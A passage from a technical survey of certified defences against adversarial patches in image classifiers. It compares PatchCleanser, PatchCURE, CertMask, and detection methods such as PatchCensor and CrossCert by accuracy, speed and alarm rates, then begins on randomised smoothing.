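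But the two networks also differ in their pretraining method. A masked autoencoder is trained on incomplete images, which may make up for the smaller dataset. In column voting, masked-autoencoder pretraining raised certified accuracy by about 2 points. If it does the same under double masking, the smaller dataset lowered certified accuracy by about 3 points instead of 1. Neither paper reports a run that changes only the data or only the method, so the gain from this pretraining under double masking is unknown. These studies report no results for ResNets pretrained this way.

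The one-point difference between the two types of pretraining may not mean much, because results from two groups using nearly the same recipe can differ by as much. When Saha and colleagues repeated the Random Cutout training, the transformer's certified accuracy was 0.9 points lower than in the original paper and the ResNet's was 1.3 points higher.

The later result shows that a transformer can certify 61% of ImageNet without extra data, 8 percentage points more than the ResNet in the original comparison. With either type of pretraining, the defence certified 74% of the images it classified correctly. This suggests that the larger dataset improved recognition in general and had little specific effect on tolerance of masks.

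### Newer networks

Few certified results seem to exist for networks newer than ConvNeXt, the 2022 design that is the most recent in the comparisons above. Lyu and colleagues later test their masking defence on vision transformers and ResNets, and Zhou and colleagues still use a base-size vision transformer in *MRCert*, a 2026 defence that applies up to four masks at once.

Many current applications use image encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled images, or CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. These encoders need an added classification step, and the certificate then applies to the encoder and that step together. The proof holds without changes, but how many images could be certified this way is an open question. High accuracy on complete images is not enough to predict the number, as the SVHN results show.

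### Testing a candidate on a sample

An operator can evaluate a particular network by measuring its accuracy under the worst pair of masks. The simplest way is to run the full certification procedure on a labelled sample, which directly estimates certified robust accuracy.

A sample of 1,000 images needs at most 666,000 passes, which would take about three hours at the 16.7 milliseconds per pass that Xiang and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16. If the true figure is near 60%, the estimate will usually be within 3 percentage points of it. For example, the transformer certified 63.6% of a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images and 62.1% of the full set. Candidates should all run on the same images, because a difficult sample then lowers every result and distorts the comparison less.

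The two-round search from Greedy Cutout is a quicker first test, taking 71 passes per image, or about 20 minutes for the same sample. The program should reject an image if any of the 71 answers is wrong, even if the wrong answer did not have the highest loss. With many classes, a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a right one. For example, a network can be right when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.3, but wrong when it gives that label 0.45 and another label 0.5.

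All 71 copies are among the 666 that certification checks, so an image with even one wrong answer cannot be certified. An image that passes may still fail under another pair, so the quick test gives an upper bound on the sample's certified accuracy. The operator can use this bound to discard weak candidate networks, then run the remaining 595 copies only for images that passed.

The test should use the masks, colour normalisation and type of images planned for deployment. If the operator intends to retrain the network on images with squares masked out, the test should come after that training, because it can change the ranking. On CIFAR-10, ResMLP had a certified accuracy of 62.0% before this training, compared with 39.4% for the ResNet. Afterwards, the ResNet was slightly ahead, with 78.8% compared with 78.0%.

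## Reducing the computation a wrapper needs

PatchCleanser changes only the input, so it works with any classifier but cannot reuse anything the network has already computed. Each masked image therefore needs a complete forward pass.

The defence's computational overhead depends on how it is measured. In the original timing, which processed one image at a time, the defended vision transformer took about 40 times as long as the undefended one. Xiang and colleagues timed the defence again for *PATCHCURE*, on an RTX A4000 graphics processor. It processed 2.1 images per second, compared with 191.7 for the undefended network, which was 91 times as fast. Classifying an image with the defence takes as many arithmetic operations as 68 ordinary passes. These figures are averages over clean images, some of which need second-round masks because the first-round predictions disagree.

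Increasing the batch size from 4 to 32 images did not speed up PatchCleanser, which still processed 2.1 images per second. Spreading the masked copies over several graphics processors reduces the delay but not the total computation. Xiang and colleagues also suggest defending only some frames of a video, but then the other frames have no certificate.

### Fewer and larger masks

The simplest saving is to use fewer masks. Each one then has to be larger, so that the set still hides every possible patch. For a 32-pixel patch, the formulas for a covering mask set give:

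| Masks | Mask width in pixels | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks, at most | Distinct masked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 33% | 63% | 10 |
| 9 | 96 | 18% | 37% | 45 |
| 16 | 80 | 13% | 26% | 136 |
| 25 | 70 | 10% | 20% | 325 |
| 36 | 64 | 8% | 16% | 666 |

The last column is the most passes that double masking can need if the program stores its answers.

Xiang and colleagues measured this trade-off with ViT-B/16 on 5,000 random ImageNet images. Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 4 cut the time per image from 672.4 to 78.8 milliseconds, which is less than five times the undefended network's time. Certified robust accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%. Certified accuracy fell more because two of the larger masks can hide up to 63% of the image.

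Certified accuracy rises steeply with the first few extra masks and then levels off, so an intermediate number may be the better choice. In *PATCHCURE*, a fast setting of PatchCleanser reached 82.0% clean and 55.1% certified accuracy at 12.5 images per second. It used about as many operations as 12 ordinary passes, which is more consistent with nine masks than with four. The network was also pretrained differently, so the 11-point advantage over the four-mask result does not come from the extra masks alone.

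The operator can change the number of masks without accessing or retraining the network. They only have to rerun the certification procedure, because a certificate for one mask set does not apply to another.

### A second round with a lower worst case

Under attack, double masking may have to work through most of its 666 pictures. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative, called challenger masking, whose worst case grows only in proportion to the number of masks:

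1. Put each mask on the image in turn and record the answer. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Choose one mask at random as the current winner.
3. Choose a challenger, which is any remaining mask whose answer differs from the winner's, and run the network with both masks on the image.
4. If the new answer matches the challenger's, the challenger becomes the winner and the old winner drops out. Otherwise the challenger drops out.
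5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the remaining masks have the same answer, and return it.

Each comparison takes one pass and eliminates one mask. With 36 masks there are at most 35 comparisons, so the procedure never needs more than 71 passes. At 16.7 milliseconds per pass, 71 passes take about 1.2 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for 666 passes.

The certificate still requires two-mask correctness. Let h be a mask that hides the patch. With h on the image, the network predicts the correct label y under any second mask. So when h is compared with a mask that gives a different label, the two-mask prediction is y. This matches the label from h alone, and h is kept. Since h is never eliminated, the last remaining label must be y. Certified robust accuracy is therefore the same as with double masking.

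Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong label can be chosen even when adding a second mask changes the prediction. Suppose a set has four masks, A to D, and the picture shows a dog on a sofa. Mask C hides the dog, so the model predicts "sofa", while it predicts "dog" with each of the other three. Adding A or B to C leaves the prediction as "sofa", but adding D, which covers half of the sofa, changes it to "pillow".

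Double masking discards sofa because the second-round answers disagree, and it returns dog. In challenger masking, C beats A and B. C also eliminates D if D is the challenger, because pillow is not D's answer. Challenger masking therefore returns dog only if it starts with D, and returns sofa if it starts with A, B or C.

Such errors occur only on images without a certificate. The random choices can also make the defended model return different labels for the same uncertified image. A fixed order would avoid this without affecting the proof.

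Xiang and colleagues prefer double masking for its accuracy, but challenger masking is more useful for an operator with a strict time limit. It speeds up only the deployed procedure, and certifying a test image still requires classifying all 666 masked pictures.

### Masking features instead of pixels

Both of these methods reduce the number of passes, whereas PatchCURE (Xiang et al.) makes each pass shorter. It runs the first part of the network once, on the unmasked image, and then masks the resulting features, so only the remaining layers have to run again for each mask.

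This works only if the patch has not reached every feature by the time the masks are applied. PatchCURE therefore restricts the first part of the network and leaves the rest unchanged. The two parts meet at layer k. The base-size vision transformer has 12 attention layers, so k can be anything from 0 to 12.

The restricted transformer, ViT-SRF (small receptive field), replaces global attention with local attention. It divides the 14 by 14 tokens into groups, and each token attends only to tokens in its own group. The groups stay the same in every layer, so adding layers does not enlarge the receptive field.

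One layout uses groups that are 14 tokens high and 2 wide. Each group sees a strip of the image 32 pixels wide, and seven such strips make up the image. The corrupted-feature formula, with a receptive field and a stride of 32 pixels, limits the number of groups that a 32-pixel patch can affect to

⌈(32 + 32 − 1) / 32⌉ = 2.

The patch affects only one group if it lines up exactly with the strip. A mask two groups wide therefore hides all the damage wherever the patch is. By default, PatchCURE moves its masks one step at a time, which gives six mask positions here. The same calculation for the three layouts tested on ImageNet gives:

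| Tokens per group (height × width) | Groups the patch can affect | Mask positions | Features hidden by two masks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 | 2 of 7 | 6 | 57% |
| 14 × 1 | 3 of 14 | 12 | 43% |
| 2 × 2 | 4 of 49 | 36 | 16% |

In the 14 × 2 layout, local attention reduces the number of attention scores per layer from 38,416 to about 5,500, but rearranging the tokens and adding class tokens for the groups takes up most of the time saved. Without any defence, the 14 × 2 network processed 195.2 images per second, compared with 191.7 for the ordinary transformer. The 2 × 2 network, which has 49 groups, was slower at 166.7.

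After the first k layers, double masking runs as before, but on the feature map instead of the image. The attacker can change the features only inside a block that at least one mask hides. The answer is therefore certified if the remaining layers give the correct label under every pair of masks, because then no change inside such a block can alter it.

The first fact depends on keeping the groups completely separate, as with the bands in column voting.

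If the first-round answers agree, n masks cost about

(k + n(12 − k)) / 12

ordinary passes. With the six masks of the 14 × 2 layout, this gives 1.4 passes for k = 11, 3.5 for k = 6 and 6 for k = 0. The measured slowdown is larger, about 5.6 times for k = 6, partly because some images need a second round. At k = 12, the only steps left after masking are averaging the features and applying one linear layer, so even dozens of masks hardly affect the time.

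### Accuracy, robustness and speed

The following results are for ImageNet with one 32-pixel patch. Xiang and colleagues measured all speeds on the same graphics processor, in batches of four. They took ECViT's accuracies from its original paper and reimplemented its inference procedure to time it.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
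| PatchCURE 14 × 2, k = 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE 14 × 1, k = 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE 2 × 2, k = 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE 14 × 2, k = 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| PatchCURE 14 × 2, k = 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE 14 × 2, k = 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE 14 × 1, k = 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCURE 2 × 2, k = 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
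| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |

A certified defence can run at almost the speed of an undefended network. The fastest version of PatchCURE is 84 times as fast as ECViT, with clean accuracy within 0.3 points of ECViT's and certified accuracy 2.5 points higher. Compared with the most robust setting of PatchCleanser, its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower and its certified accuracy 16.9 points lower.

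Most of the lost clean accuracy comes from the restricted attention. The undefended 14 × 2 network reaches 79.4%, 4.3 points below the ordinary transformer, and masking its features lowers accuracy by another 1.1 points.

Moving the split to an earlier layer mainly restores clean accuracy. Moving it from k = 12 to k = 6 raises the 14 × 2 version's clean accuracy by 3.5 points and its certified accuracy by 3.3, but cuts its speed to less than a fifth of what it was at k = 12. Moving it from k = 6 to k = 0 adds less than half a point to either accuracy. Certified accuracy stays below 48% because two masks can hide 57% of the features wherever the split is.

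Smaller groups raise that limit. At k = 0, the 2 × 2 version masks 64-pixel squares in 36 positions, almost exactly as PatchCleanser does, and its results are, as expected, nearly identical.

Xiang and colleagues describe PatchCURE as the most robust and accurate option at every speed, counting PatchCleanser as its k = 0 case. In the table, however, PatchCleanser's fast setting is faster than the 14 × 1 version with k = 0 and certifies more images. An operator who can accept about 12 images per second may therefore gain nothing from restricting the network. PatchCURE has a clear advantage only at higher speeds, which PatchCleanser does not reach.

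The method for combining features matters as much as the restricted network. Xiang and colleagues also applied PatchGuard's robust masking to the same networks. With the 14 × 2 layout, robust masking certified 23.1% of the images, compared with 44.2% for double masking. It was only slightly faster, at 193.4 images per second.

The two certification conditions explain the direction of this gap. PatchGuard requires the correct class's score with two windows removed to exceed a rival class's score with only one removed. Double masking compares the scores with the same two windows removed from both classes. If the local scores are the same and none is negative, an image that passes PatchGuard's test also passes double masking's, but one that passes double masking's may still fail PatchGuard's.

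Because the masks take little computation at k = 12, PatchCURE can also handle a stronger attacker efficiently. Against two 32-pixel patches, each first-round mask must be a combination of two masks, and certification involves up to four masks at once. The 2 × 2 version still processed 164.6 images per second and certified 34.9% of the images.

### The limits of restricted groups

The number of images the fast versions can certify falls quickly as the patch grows. In the 14 × 2 layout, a patch 66 pixels wide can touch four of the seven groups, so two masks can hide all the features. The fast version can then certify at most the images of whichever class the network predicts for an empty feature map. PatchCleanser still certified 46.1% of ImageNet for a 64-pixel patch.

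The loss also depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, with images enlarged to 224 pixels and a 2% patch, the fastest version certified 67.6% of images and PatchCleanser 86.5%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the 14 × 2 version with k = 6 labelled 95.7% of the clean images correctly but certified only 33.8%, perhaps because its full-height masks often hide the digit completely.

PatchCURE requires retraining the network and access to its layers. For the transformers, Xiang and colleagues started from a masked autoencoder and fine-tuned it on ImageNet with random masks on the features at layer k. Changing the split or layout later will probably require retraining, because the network was trained with masks at only one layer.

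Moving the split can be an alternative to using a larger model. With k = 9, the base-size network reached 80.0% clean and 46.7% certified accuracy, processed 58.4 images per second, and used 516 megabytes of memory. The large network with every layer restricted was about as fast and at most one percentage point more accurate, but used 1,203 megabytes.

For a ResNet, the restricted part is BagNet, which Xiang and colleagues trained from scratch. The best versions with the entire network restricted certified 44.1% and 42.2% of ImageNet at 115 to 137 images per second, less than half the speed of an undefended ResNet-50. Two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which of these figures belongs to the 17-pixel receptive field and which to the 33-pixel one. PatchCleanser with an ordinary ResNet-50 certified 53.1% at 10.6 images per second.

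All these speeds were measured on a workstation graphics processor. Xiang and colleagues leave tests on small embedded devices, such as those in vehicles or cameras, to future work.

### CertMask's single round

CertMask is meant to remove the second round without changing the network. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 75.5% for a vision transformer, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's, and 69.8% for a ResNet, compared with PatchCleanser's 53.0%. The vision transformer's clean accuracy is 84.5%. If these were valid recovery certificates, the results would be the best of any defence discussed so far.

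The defence relies on k-fold coverage, where k now stands for the number of masks that hide each possible patch. A mask M pixels wide hides a patch p pixels wide if the patch's centre lies in the middle M − p pixels of the mask. Placing these middle stretches side by side covers the image once. To cover it k times, CertMask uses overlapping grids, with a stretches over each point horizontally and b vertically, so that k = ab. On an image L pixels wide and high, this takes

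⌈aL / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL / (M − p)⌉

masks. For the 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks and six-fold coverage, with a = 3 and b = 2. With L = 224 and p = 32, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

That is more than the 666 distinct pictures that PatchCleanser needs in its worst case, and 33 times the number in its usual first round. Lyu and colleagues correctly describe CertMask's computation as linear in the number of masks and PatchCleanser's as quadratic, but CertMask starts with far more masks. They give no running times to support the claimed gain in efficiency.

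The certificate has a more serious problem. The decision rule, which looks for a label that appears exactly k times and otherwise takes the most common one, can fail if the attacker leaves a few extra answers correct or makes a wrong label appear k times. Suppose six of the 1,176 masks hide the patch on a picture of a dog:

| Answers | Label returned |
|---|---|
| 6 dog, 1,170 cat | dog |
| 7 dog, 1,169 cat | cat |
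| 7 dog, 6 fox, 1,163 cat | fox |
| 6 dog, 6 fox, 1,164 cat | the rule does not decide between dog and fox |

The rule recovers the correct label only in the first case. The second case is probably more typical of a real attack, because neighbouring masks are only 5 to 8 pixels apart. Many masks therefore hide all but a thin edge of the patch, and the network may well predict "dog" for those too.

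The number of masks that hide the patch can exceed six. The rule requires exactly k such masks, but the theorems guarantee only at least k. Vertically, the masks start every 8 pixels, and a 48-pixel mask hides a 32-pixel patch if it starts 0 to 16 pixels above the patch's top edge. That range usually includes two starting positions, but it includes three if the patch lines up with a mask. The correct label can then appear more than six times without any effort by the attacker.

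The classifier's predictions and the decision rule do not appear in any of the four proofs in the supplement, but according to the abstract in the AAAI proceedings, the paper proves that the coverage condition is sufficient for certification.

A better counting rule would not close the gap. Suppose two patch locations are so far apart that no mask hides both. One attacker places a patch at the first location on a picture of a dog. The masks that cover the patch yield the label "dog", and the attacker makes the masks over the second location yield "cat". Another attacker places a patch at the second location on a picture of a cat. The masks that cover this patch yield "cat", and the attacker makes the masks over the first location yield "dog". If the attackers also produce the same labels for all other masks, the two pictures give identical results. Any rule based only on these labels must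 return the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

A particular classifier might resist such attacks, but a certificate valid for any classifier must cover them. Increasing k does not help, because the attacker can still choose two locations with no masks in common. The second round of double masking avoids this problem.

CertMask's results for different values of k also raise doubts. For a 3% patch, raising k from 1 to 6 lowered certified accuracy from 78.6% to 74.0% and raised clean accuracy from 82.0% to 84.5%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher clean accuracy to a larger k reducing the number of masks, but their formula gives 196 masks for k = 1 and 1,080 for k = 6. A simpler explanation is that, under the decision rule with k = 1, a single wrong answer on a clean image can overrule 195 correct ones because it appears exactly once.

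CertMask's figures may measure only certified detection, which is a weaker property. Xiang and colleagues found that Minority Reports, which only raises an alarm, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet with the same type of transformer and patch, close to CertMask's 75.5%. *CrossCert* also classifies agreement among single-mask answers as a method of certified detection. If CertMask's certification procedure checks only that every single-mask answer is correct, its figures would belong with those of alarm-based defences. Lyu and colleagues do not describe the procedure in enough detail to confirm this.

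An operator should not treat CertMask's output as a certified label until someone proves that its decision rule is safe. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) keeps the second round, checking every pair of masks before certifying an image, and changes only how the network learns to handle masks.

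## Accepting an alarm instead of a corrected answer

A recovery certificate guarantees that the defended model returns the correct label whatever the patch contains. Certified detection, the weaker guarantee that CertMask's figures may describe, also allows the model to raise an alarm. If y is the correct label of a certified image x, then for every x′ in A(x)

D(x′) = y, or D raises an alarm.

An attacker can still prevent an answer but cannot get a wrong one past the defence unnoticed.

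An alarm is enough when someone or something can then take over. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) gives the example of a driving assistant that asks the driver to take over or switches to a cautious manoeuvre. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a checkpoint where staff could give less attention to people and objects that pass without an alarm.

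Detection is not enough when nobody can take over in time, or when the attacker benefits from the alarm. Xiang and colleagues point out in *PatchCleanser* that an attacker can force an alarm-based defence to withhold its answer every time. A patch on a road sign could make every passing car hand control to its driver, and drivers who get used to such alarms may start to ignore them.

### Why one round of masks is enough

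The simplest detector uses a covering mask set, as PatchCleanser does, but applies only one mask at a time:

1. Run the network on the unmasked image and record its answer.
2. Run it again with each mask in turn.
3. If all the answers agree, return that label. Otherwise raise an alarm.

A clean image x qualifies for a certificate if

F(x ⊙ m) = y for every m in M.

The guarantee holds because, for any attacked image x′, some mask h hides the patch. The attacked and clean images are identical under h, so the network predicts y. If the detector raises no alarm, the predictions under all the other masks are also y, so the detector returns y.

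Recovery needs a second round because a disagreement does not show which answer is right, as with the dog and cat pictures in the discussion of CertMask. The detector does not have to choose between the answers, because its guarantee allows it to raise an alarm instead.

With 36 masks, the detector never needs more than 37 passes, even under attack, while double masking can need 666. Certification requires only the 36 masked pictures. Two-mask correctness includes the detector's condition, so with the same network and masks, every image certified for recovery is also certified for detection.

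### Minority Reports

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park et al., 2020) introduced this approach for small images. Against a 5 × 5 pixel patch on CIFAR-10, the defence slides a 7 × 7 grey square over the image one pixel at a time, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 masked copies. Because the square is two pixels wider than the patch, it hides the patch completely at every position in a 3 × 3 block. Under attack, the model may predict the correct label only on these nine copies, a small minority, hence the name.

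Each 3 by 3 block votes for a class if the network's average confidence in that class reaches a threshold. The average leaves out the lowest of the nine values, so a single low outlier doesn't pull it down. A block abstains if no class reaches the threshold. If two different classes receive votes, the defence raises an alarm. Otherwise, it returns the class that received votes.

An image is certified if every block votes for the correct class. Wherever the patch is, one block hides it in all nine positions and keeps its correct vote, so a vote for any other class causes an alarm. A single abstention prevents certification, because the attacker could place the patch where only the abstaining block hides it.

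The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and certificates. McCoyd and colleagues report three settings for CIFAR-10 and count an alarm on a clean image as an error:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Medium threshold | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| High threshold | 92.4% | 43.8% |

The network itself classifies 92.5% of the images correctly. A high threshold preserves almost all of that accuracy because uncertain blocks abstain instead of causing an alarm, but these abstentions also prevent many images from being certified.

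Using one mask per pixel is impractical for large images. *CrossCert* cites an estimate of almost a month for ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues avoided this by running Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's mask set.

### Hiding tokens instead of pixels

PatchCensor, the defence of Huang and colleagues, applies the simple detector to a vision transformer but hides tokens instead of pixels. For every hidden token j, it sets the attention weight aᵢⱼ to zero, so no other token receives information from j. If this holds in every layer and for the class token too, the final answer depends only on the visible squares, even though the hidden tokens may still contain traces of the patch.

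A 32-pixel patch can overlap up to 3 tokens along each axis, so each mask hides a block of 3 by 3 tokens. On a 14 by 14 grid, this block can be placed in 12 × 12 = 144 positions. Huang and colleagues call their method exhaustive testing because these masks cover every possible patch position. Each mask hides 4.6% of the image, compared with 8% for PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks, but the detector needs 145 passes instead of 37.

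PatchCensor leaves the network's weights unchanged but needs access to the attention layers, so it cannot defend a model that accepts only images and returns only labels. With a public base-size transformer and no retraining, it reached 81.8% clean accuracy and 67.2% certified detection accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch (the abstract gives 67.1%). Fine-tuning with randomly hidden blocks raised the certified figure to 69.4%.

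For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran Minority Reports on ResNet-50 with the same number of masks. Without retraining, ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 56.0%, although its clean accuracy was only about one point below the transformer's. On a sample of 1,000 images, the smallest of three transformers had both the highest certified accuracy and the shortest delay.

Skipping the retraining can be costly on other tasks. On a collection of German traffic signs, the unmodified network classified 97.4% of the images correctly, but PatchCensor certified only 40.9% and raised an alarm on 59% of the clean images. Huang and colleagues suggest that a sign fills most of its picture, so a mask easily hides an important detail. Fine-tuning raised the certified figure to 70.3%. (The paper's overview table lists 83.7%, but its detailed results give the lower value.)

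ViP's alarm mode uses the same rule as PatchCensor but starts from a masked autoencoder. It reaches 83.7% clean accuracy and 74.6% certified detection accuracy on ImageNet. *CrossCert* suggests that the different pretraining accounts for much of the gain over PatchCensor, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

### What the absence of an alarm means

An image that raises no alarm may still contain a patch. Huang and colleagues show this with a photograph of a mud turtle. On the clean image, 69 of the network's answers were mud turtle and 53 were terrapin, so PatchCensor raised an alarm. After the researchers added a patch, all 122 answers were terrapin, and PatchCensor returned that wrong label without an alarm. The network had already answered terrapin on the clean image under the masks that hid the patch, so the attacker only had to change the other answers.

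The certificate therefore describes clean test images. A certified detection accuracy of 67.2% means that, on up to 32.8% of similar images, a patch might produce a wrong answer without an alarm. The real risk is close to this limit, because when Zhou and colleagues attacked the simple detector with 32-pixel patches, they succeeded on almost all the ImageNet images it could not certify. Certifying incoming images that may already contain a patch is a separate problem, which Zhou and colleagues address in *MRCert*.

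### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm is an alarm on a clean image that the network classifies correctly. The simple detector raises no alarm on such an image exactly when all the masked answers are correct, which is also the condition for a certificate. Every clean image that is classified correctly but not certified therefore causes a false alarm. With ViP, 83.7% of images are classified correctly and 74.6% are also certified, so 9.1% of all images cause false alarms.

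A confidence threshold can shift this balance in either direction. PatchGuard++, an earlier detector by Xiang and Mittal, ignores a disagreeing answer unless the network's confidence in it exceeds the threshold. This causes fewer false alarms, but an image qualifies for certification only if the network is both correct and confident under every mask.

HiCert, a 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues, instead raises additional alarms if any masked answer disagrees with the unmasked one, or if an agreeing answer has a confidence below the threshold. An image qualifies for certification even when some masked answers are wrong, as long as the network's confidence in each wrong answer is below the threshold.

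The proof again uses the mask h that hides the patch. Suppose the attacked image gets a wrong label. If the label under h is correct, the two labels differ and HiCert raises an alarm. If the label under h is also wrong, its confidence is low, and the attacker cannot change that confidence because h hides the patch. The low confidence makes HiCert raise an alarm whether or not the two wrong labels agree.

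Zhou and colleagues tested all three rules on the same network, a base-size transformer with a clean accuracy of 82.5%. They used pixel masks against a 2% patch on ImageNet:

| Rule | Certified detection accuracy | False alarms, share of correctly classified images | Alarms on all clean images | Correct answers among silent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 82.7% |
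| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Simple detector | 69.3% | 16.0% | 24.1% | 91.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 56.6% | 97.5% |

Each gain in certified accuracy comes with more alarms. With a threshold of 1, HiCert would raise an alarm on every image and could certify them all, but it would never return a usable answer. Certified detection accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the alarm rate.

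Suppose a checkpoint photographs 10,000 objects a day, 10 of them with a patch, and the network performs as it does on ImageNet. The simple detector raises an alarm on 24.1% of the 9,990 clean photographs, or about 2,400 a day, and on at most 10 attacked ones. At 30 seconds per alarm, staff spend about 20 hours a day checking them, and more than 99% of the alarms involve no attack. About 1,100 of the alarms on clean photographs are still useful because the network had misclassified the photograph.

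HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 would increase the checking time to about 47 hours a day. PatchGuard++ with a threshold of 0.5 would reduce it to less than 7 hours but would certify about 8 percentage points fewer images than the simple detector. The best rule depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with losing half a minute of someone's time.

### Guaranteeing that no alarm will sound

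None of these detectors limits how often an attacker can set off the alarm. *CrossCert* guarantees such a limit by running two recovery defences, PatchCleanser and column voting, on every image. It returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alarm if column voting gives a different one.

If both defences have a recovery certificate for an image and agree on its label, both return that label under every allowed attack. They never disagree, so the patch can't change the answer or trigger an alarm. *CrossCert* calls this an unwavering certificate.

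An image has a detection certificate if PatchCleanser and column voting give the same label on the clean image and at least one of them has a recovery certificate for it. If column voting has the recovery certificate, it still returns the original label when an attacker changes PatchCleanser's, and the disagreement causes an alarm. If PatchCleanser has the recovery certificate, the attacker cannot change its label.

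The full method can also certify images for which neither defence has a recovery certificate. For every patch position, it lists the wrong labels that an attacker might force each defence to output. If no position has a wrong label on both lists, the two defences cannot make the same mistake.

This analysis required a small change to PatchCleanser. When a certified image is attacked, the original procedure may return the majority label, which is correct but looks the same as a wrong one. *CrossCert* therefore runs the second round for every mask, not just those whose predictions differ from the majority. For a certified image, the procedure then always ends in either first-round agreement or a confirmed label, so the defence can safely raise an alarm whenever it falls back on the majority label.

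For a 2% patch on ImageNet, CrossCert's clean accuracy was 81.8%. Its certified detection accuracy was 63.2%, the share of images that it classified correctly and for which no patch could cause a wrong answer without an alarm. Its unwavering accuracy, the share for which no patch could cause an alarm either, was 39.5%. Unwavering accuracy cannot exceed the share of images that column voting certifies, because it requires a certificate from both defences. This figure matters most to an operator who expects deliberate false alarms.

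### Comparing the published figures

The following results are all for a 2% patch on ImageNet. An image is certified if the network classifies it correctly when clean and every attack on it either fails or causes an alarm.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Do false alarms lower clean accuracy? | Certified detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViP | 83.7% | No | 74.6% |
| Minority Reports, vision transformer | Depends on threshold | Yes | Up to 74.3% |
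| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | 82.7% | No | 69.4% |
| CrossCert | 81.8% | No | 63.2% |
| ScaleCert | 58.5% | Yes | 55.4% |
| PatchGuard++ | 61.6% | Yes | 33.9% |

ScaleCert and the original PatchGuard++ use convolutional networks with small receptive fields, which explains much of their lower clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues list 28.0% to 39.0% for PatchGuard++, depending on its threshold. Zhou and colleagues note that ScaleCert's guarantee is not deterministic, unlike those of the other detectors.

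Even the clean accuracies in this table are not directly comparable. For example, Huang and colleagues list 92.5% for all three Minority Reports settings on CIFAR-10 because they report the network's accuracy and ignore alarms. McCoyd and colleagues had reported 78.8%, 90.6% and 92.4% for the same settings.

Ranking detection figures against recovery figures would be even more misleading. ViP's 74.6% includes images on which an attacker can prevent any answer, while PatchCleanser's 62.1% includes only images on which it always returns the correct label. Xiang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving Minority Reports and PatchCleanser the same masks. When both had a clean accuracy of about 84%, with false alarms counted as errors, both certified about 60% of the images. At that alarm rate, Minority Reports gave a weaker guarantee without certifying more images, though it needed fewer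 passes under attack.

Detection has a clearer advantage against large patches. For a patch covering a quarter of the image, PatchCleanser certified 20.5% of ImageNet for recovery, while PatchCensor certified 37.1% for detection without retraining and 45.6% with it. But the version without retraining raised an alarm on 61% of the clean images, so whoever handles the alarms would have to deal with most of them.

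## Wrapping any classifier with random noise

Masks work against changes confined to one region. If an attacker alters every pixel slightly, no mask can cover all the changes, so the proof for double masking no longer applies. Randomised smoothing is the general wrapper for this case. It classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Like PatchCleanser, it needs only the network's predicted labels.

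The threat model limits the total size of the change instead of its location. Let v be the difference between the attacked image and the clean one, with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the change is its L2 length,

‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … ),

where the sum runs over all colour values (150,528 of them in a 224-pixel image). The attacker may choose any v shorter than a radius R.

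### From noisy copies to a radius

*PixelDP*-style noise defences already existed when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the radius that most later work uses. To every colour value they add an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier G returns the class that the base classifier F is most likely to give for such a noisy copy. Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above one half, no change shorter than

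R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter G's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the bell curve lies.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 for p = 0.9 and to 0.13 for p = 0.6.

This version assumes that all the other answers fall in a single class. If the most likely other class has a probability q smaller than 1 − p, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.38 instead of 0.13.

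### Why the network's structure does not matter

A small change to an image can completely change a network's answer, but it only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies around the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this as the main intuition behind randomized smoothing. The proof bounds how much the shift can change the network's answers across those copies.

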